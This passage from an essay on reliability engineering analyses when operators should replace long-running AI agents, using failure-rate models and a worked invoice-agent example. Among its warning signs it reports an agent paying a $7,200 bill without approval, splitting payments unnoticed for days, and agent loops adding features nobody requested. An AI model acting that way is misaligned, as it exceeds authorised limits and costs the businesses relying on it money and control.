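| 24 hours | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| No schedule | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Drift that appears early and then stays level is not a reason to replace agents on a timer. If an agent's emails become chatty within its first 25 steps, its successor's emails will too. The operator would have to replace the agent every few minutes to avoid the change, and a reminder takes much less effort.

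The same reasoning applies after a fault. *Comparisons of policies based on relevation and replacement by a new one* (2026) compares replacing a failed unit with "minimal repair", which gets the unit working again without changing its age. The better choice depends on how the unit ages. For the invoice agent, a minimal repair might mean restoring a lost rule and letting the session continue. If older agents fail less often, the repaired agent is safer than a new one.

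### Whether agents' failure rates rise

Nobody appears to have measured how a business agent's failure rate changes over weeks of work. The closest evidence is METR's tests of how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's failure rate is constant during a task, which would give each agent a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, for example, should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model and usually about 0.6, which Ord took to mean that agents' failure rates fall during a task.

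These data support neither conclusion, though either would be a reason not to replace agents on a timer. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and fail at a constant rate of 50% per hour, while the other half are easy and fail at a constant 5% per hour. The average failure rate starts at 27.5%. After five hours, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining tasks is about 9%, even though the rate for each task never changed.

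*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if tasks differ in difficulty, but longer tasks are not systematically easier or harder per minute, a fitted shape *κ* establishes only that the shape within a task satisfies *k* ≥ *κ*. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard rate within a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard rate and varied difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

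The tests also measure length in human working time, so even if the shape were correct, an operator could not get the number of hours for the cost formula from it.

Zhao's own experiments are better evidence that the error rate can rise. Two small open models did long chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. If errors were no more likely in the second half of a 48-step chain than in the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the chance of getting all 48 right was lower than that square by about 50 percentage points on average. With gpt-oss-20b, on chains of 96 steps, the shortfall was 13 points. So for at least some of the problems, errors came faster in the second half.

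Longer tasks also made the same early steps harder. Qwen got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Huntley and Cursor give agents smaller tasks, and this result is a reason to do so from the start of a run.

In such chains, one error spoils everything after it, whereas most of the invoice agent's bills are separate, so an error on one needn't affect the next. Compaction may also lower the invoice agent's failure rate every few days by emptying its context window, in which case the relevant age would be the time since the last compaction.

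Operators can collect better evidence themselves. They would record how many hours the agent had worked before each failure, then divide the number of failures in each age group by the total hours agents worked at that age. Five failures in 500 hours during the first week and four in 400 hours during the fourth would both be 1% per hour, which gives no reason to replace agents on a timer. The comparison has to use similar work at each age, or it will have the same problem as METR's data. A company with a single agent will see too few real failures for this, so it would have to give test invoices to copies of the session.

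### Schedules, task boundaries and warning signs

A schedule is easy to run and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Its main weakness is that it can interrupt work at a bad moment. The invoice agent is also idle for most of the day, and a schedule based on calendar days would treat a quiet week like a busy one. Hours of work or the number of invoices handled would be a better measure.

Replacing an agent when it completes a task avoids most of the cost of handing over half-done work. In the invented example, suppose the timer runs out during a supplier dispute that will end in two hours. Handing over now would cost 3 units, and waiting until the dispute ends would reduce that to 1. An agent that has worked for 6.7 hours has a 7.4% chance of failing in the next two hours, and a failure would cost 9 units more than a planned handoff. Waiting therefore adds about 0.7 units of expected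 cost and saves 2 units on the handoff. The operator should wait, unless the agent has already shown a fault that could do damage in those two hours.

Some work has no clean stopping point. The invoice agent, for example, always has bills awaiting approval and suppliers awaiting replies. The end of the month is the closest it has to a stopping point, since the budget changes then anyway.

When the failure rate is constant, a timer saves nothing, but warning signs are still useful. Suppose a sign appears before eight in ten failures, early enough for a planned handoff. At the constant rate in the table, the combined loss from failures and the handoffs that prevent them would fall from 0.56 to 0.16 per hour. That benefit would disappear if false alarms caused an unnecessary handoff every two and a half hours.

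Hellström's *When to restart a long-running Claude Code session* draws on a year of running agents. It argues against restarting agents on a timer and gives four signs that it is time to restart. The table applies these signs to the invoice agent.

| Sign | In the invoice agent | What to check before replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| The context window is about 70% full | 700,000 tokens, halfway through day 4 | Whether compaction works well enough with this model |
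| The same error occurs three or more times | The bank rejects the same transfer three times | Whether the bank is at fault, since a successor would get the same error |
| The agent contradicts its instructions | It pays a $7,200 bill without asking | Whether the rule is still in its window |
| A person keeps making the same correction | A third reminder to compare bills with purchase orders | Whether the permanent rules include the instruction |

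Hellström estimates that a restart takes 30 seconds, while repairing a confused session takes at least 30 minutes. This may be about right for a coding session with its files saved, but it leaves out the time to write the handoff note, which he considers essential. To restart the invoice agent, its operator would also have to revoke a bank token and check for pending payments, so a quick repair is worth trying more often in that case.

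Someone still has to decide how serious a sign must be. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025), a paper on machine maintenance, describes a simple threshold. Replace the part when

$$p\,c_f > c_p$$

where *p* is the probability that it fails before the next check. With costs of 10 and 1, the operator would replace the agent once *p* exceeds 10%.

The result depends heavily on how often the operator checks. In the example with a rising failure rate, hourly checks would delay replacement until hour 21, at a cost of 0.46 per hour. The delay occurs because the rule compares the whole cost of a handoff with the risk of a single hour, although a fresh agent would be safer for many hours. With checks every six hours, the same rule would replace the agent at hour 6, close to the best time. An operator who checks often should therefore use a lower threshold.

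An operator has alternatives to replacing an agent that fails a check. *AgentRewind* (2026) compared three of them on long computer tasks: continuing from the current state, starting again from the beginning with lessons from earlier attempts, and returning to an earlier point in the run. Returning to an earlier point worked best, especially on longer tasks, and lost completed progress less often than starting again. The tests could restore the computer to an earlier state, but an operator cannot undo a payment that way.

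A program can also trigger resets. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for web research, abandons a search once the agent has written more than a set amount without finishing, and starts again from the original question. In a long search, the agent is often rewording a query that doesn't work. The method limits the number of resets, which is sensible for operators too, because if three successors in a row show the same fault, the cause is probably in the files, the instructions or the job itself.

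In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the agent decides when to reset. It saves a summary and a checkpoint, and the harness then clears the conversation. The new prompt describes the saved memory as containing all the critical information and includes the instruction "Trust it". Trusting the memory avoids repeated work, but it is risky for an agent that handles money, because the memory may contain a mistake or leave something out.

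I would replace the invoice agent mainly in response to warning signs, and by default at the end of the month if the replacement can wait. I would set a shorter timer only with evidence that the failure rate rises with age. The split payments that began on day 24 are enough on their own to justify replacing the agent. The open dispute is a reason to prepare the handoff carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving the agent with access to the bank.

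### What the model leaves out

The cost formula assumes that somebody notices a failure immediately, but an agent can keep working after it fails, as the invoice agent did for six days while it split payments. Unnoticed failures can reverse the conclusion about constant failure rates. Suppose nobody notices failures, each hour after a failure costs 1 unit, and a successor starts without the fault. At the constant rate used above, it would then be best to replace the agent about every seven hours, at a cost of 0.32 units per hour. Without scheduled replacement, the agent would eventually fail and stay that way, and the cost would approach 1 unit per hour.

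A timer helps in this case because it ends faults that nobody has found. A regular check can do the same with fewer resources. If the operator's software had checked each evening for bills with several payments, it would have found the first split payment on day 24.

The formula also assumes that every successor is as good as new, but some faults are in files that every successor reads. Huntley's agent built a programming language from written specifications, and he noticed only after a month that one specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways. Every pass of the loop had started with a fresh context window but the same faulty specification. Cloos and colleagues found that hourly resets left a false belief in an agent's memory file, and that deleting it improved the agent's later performance.

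If such faults build up in the files, the failure rate can rise from one successor to the next, and no replacement interval will bring it down. Huntley watches the to-do list his agents pass on and often deletes it, then has the agent write a new one from the code and specifications. The invoice agent's operator could rebuild the task ledger from the bank's records and the suppliers' emails every few months and compare it with the one the agents have been keeping.

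A loop of agents can go off course even when each run starts fresh. Dex recounts Huntley's warning about "overbaking", in which a loop that runs too long starts adding strange things nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. Dex now runs such loops once a night and merges one small change each morning. He found it useful to limit how much work the agents do before a person looks at it.

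A hundred failures that cost 10 units each add as much to an agent's average cost as one failure that costs 1,000, but a company may survive the hundred small losses and not the large one. Changing the replacement interval is a poor defence against the large loss, since even a new agent can cause it in its first hour. A payment limit at the bank is a better defence because it applies however long the agent has been running.

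The best time to replace a healthy agent may also depend on what is available to replace it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same cost formula to computers in space, and notes that operators often replace them long before they wear out because newer ones do more work per watt. Similarly, a cheaper or more reliable model could justify replacing an agent that has never made a mistake. The operator would first have to test the new model on the same work, including over long sessions.
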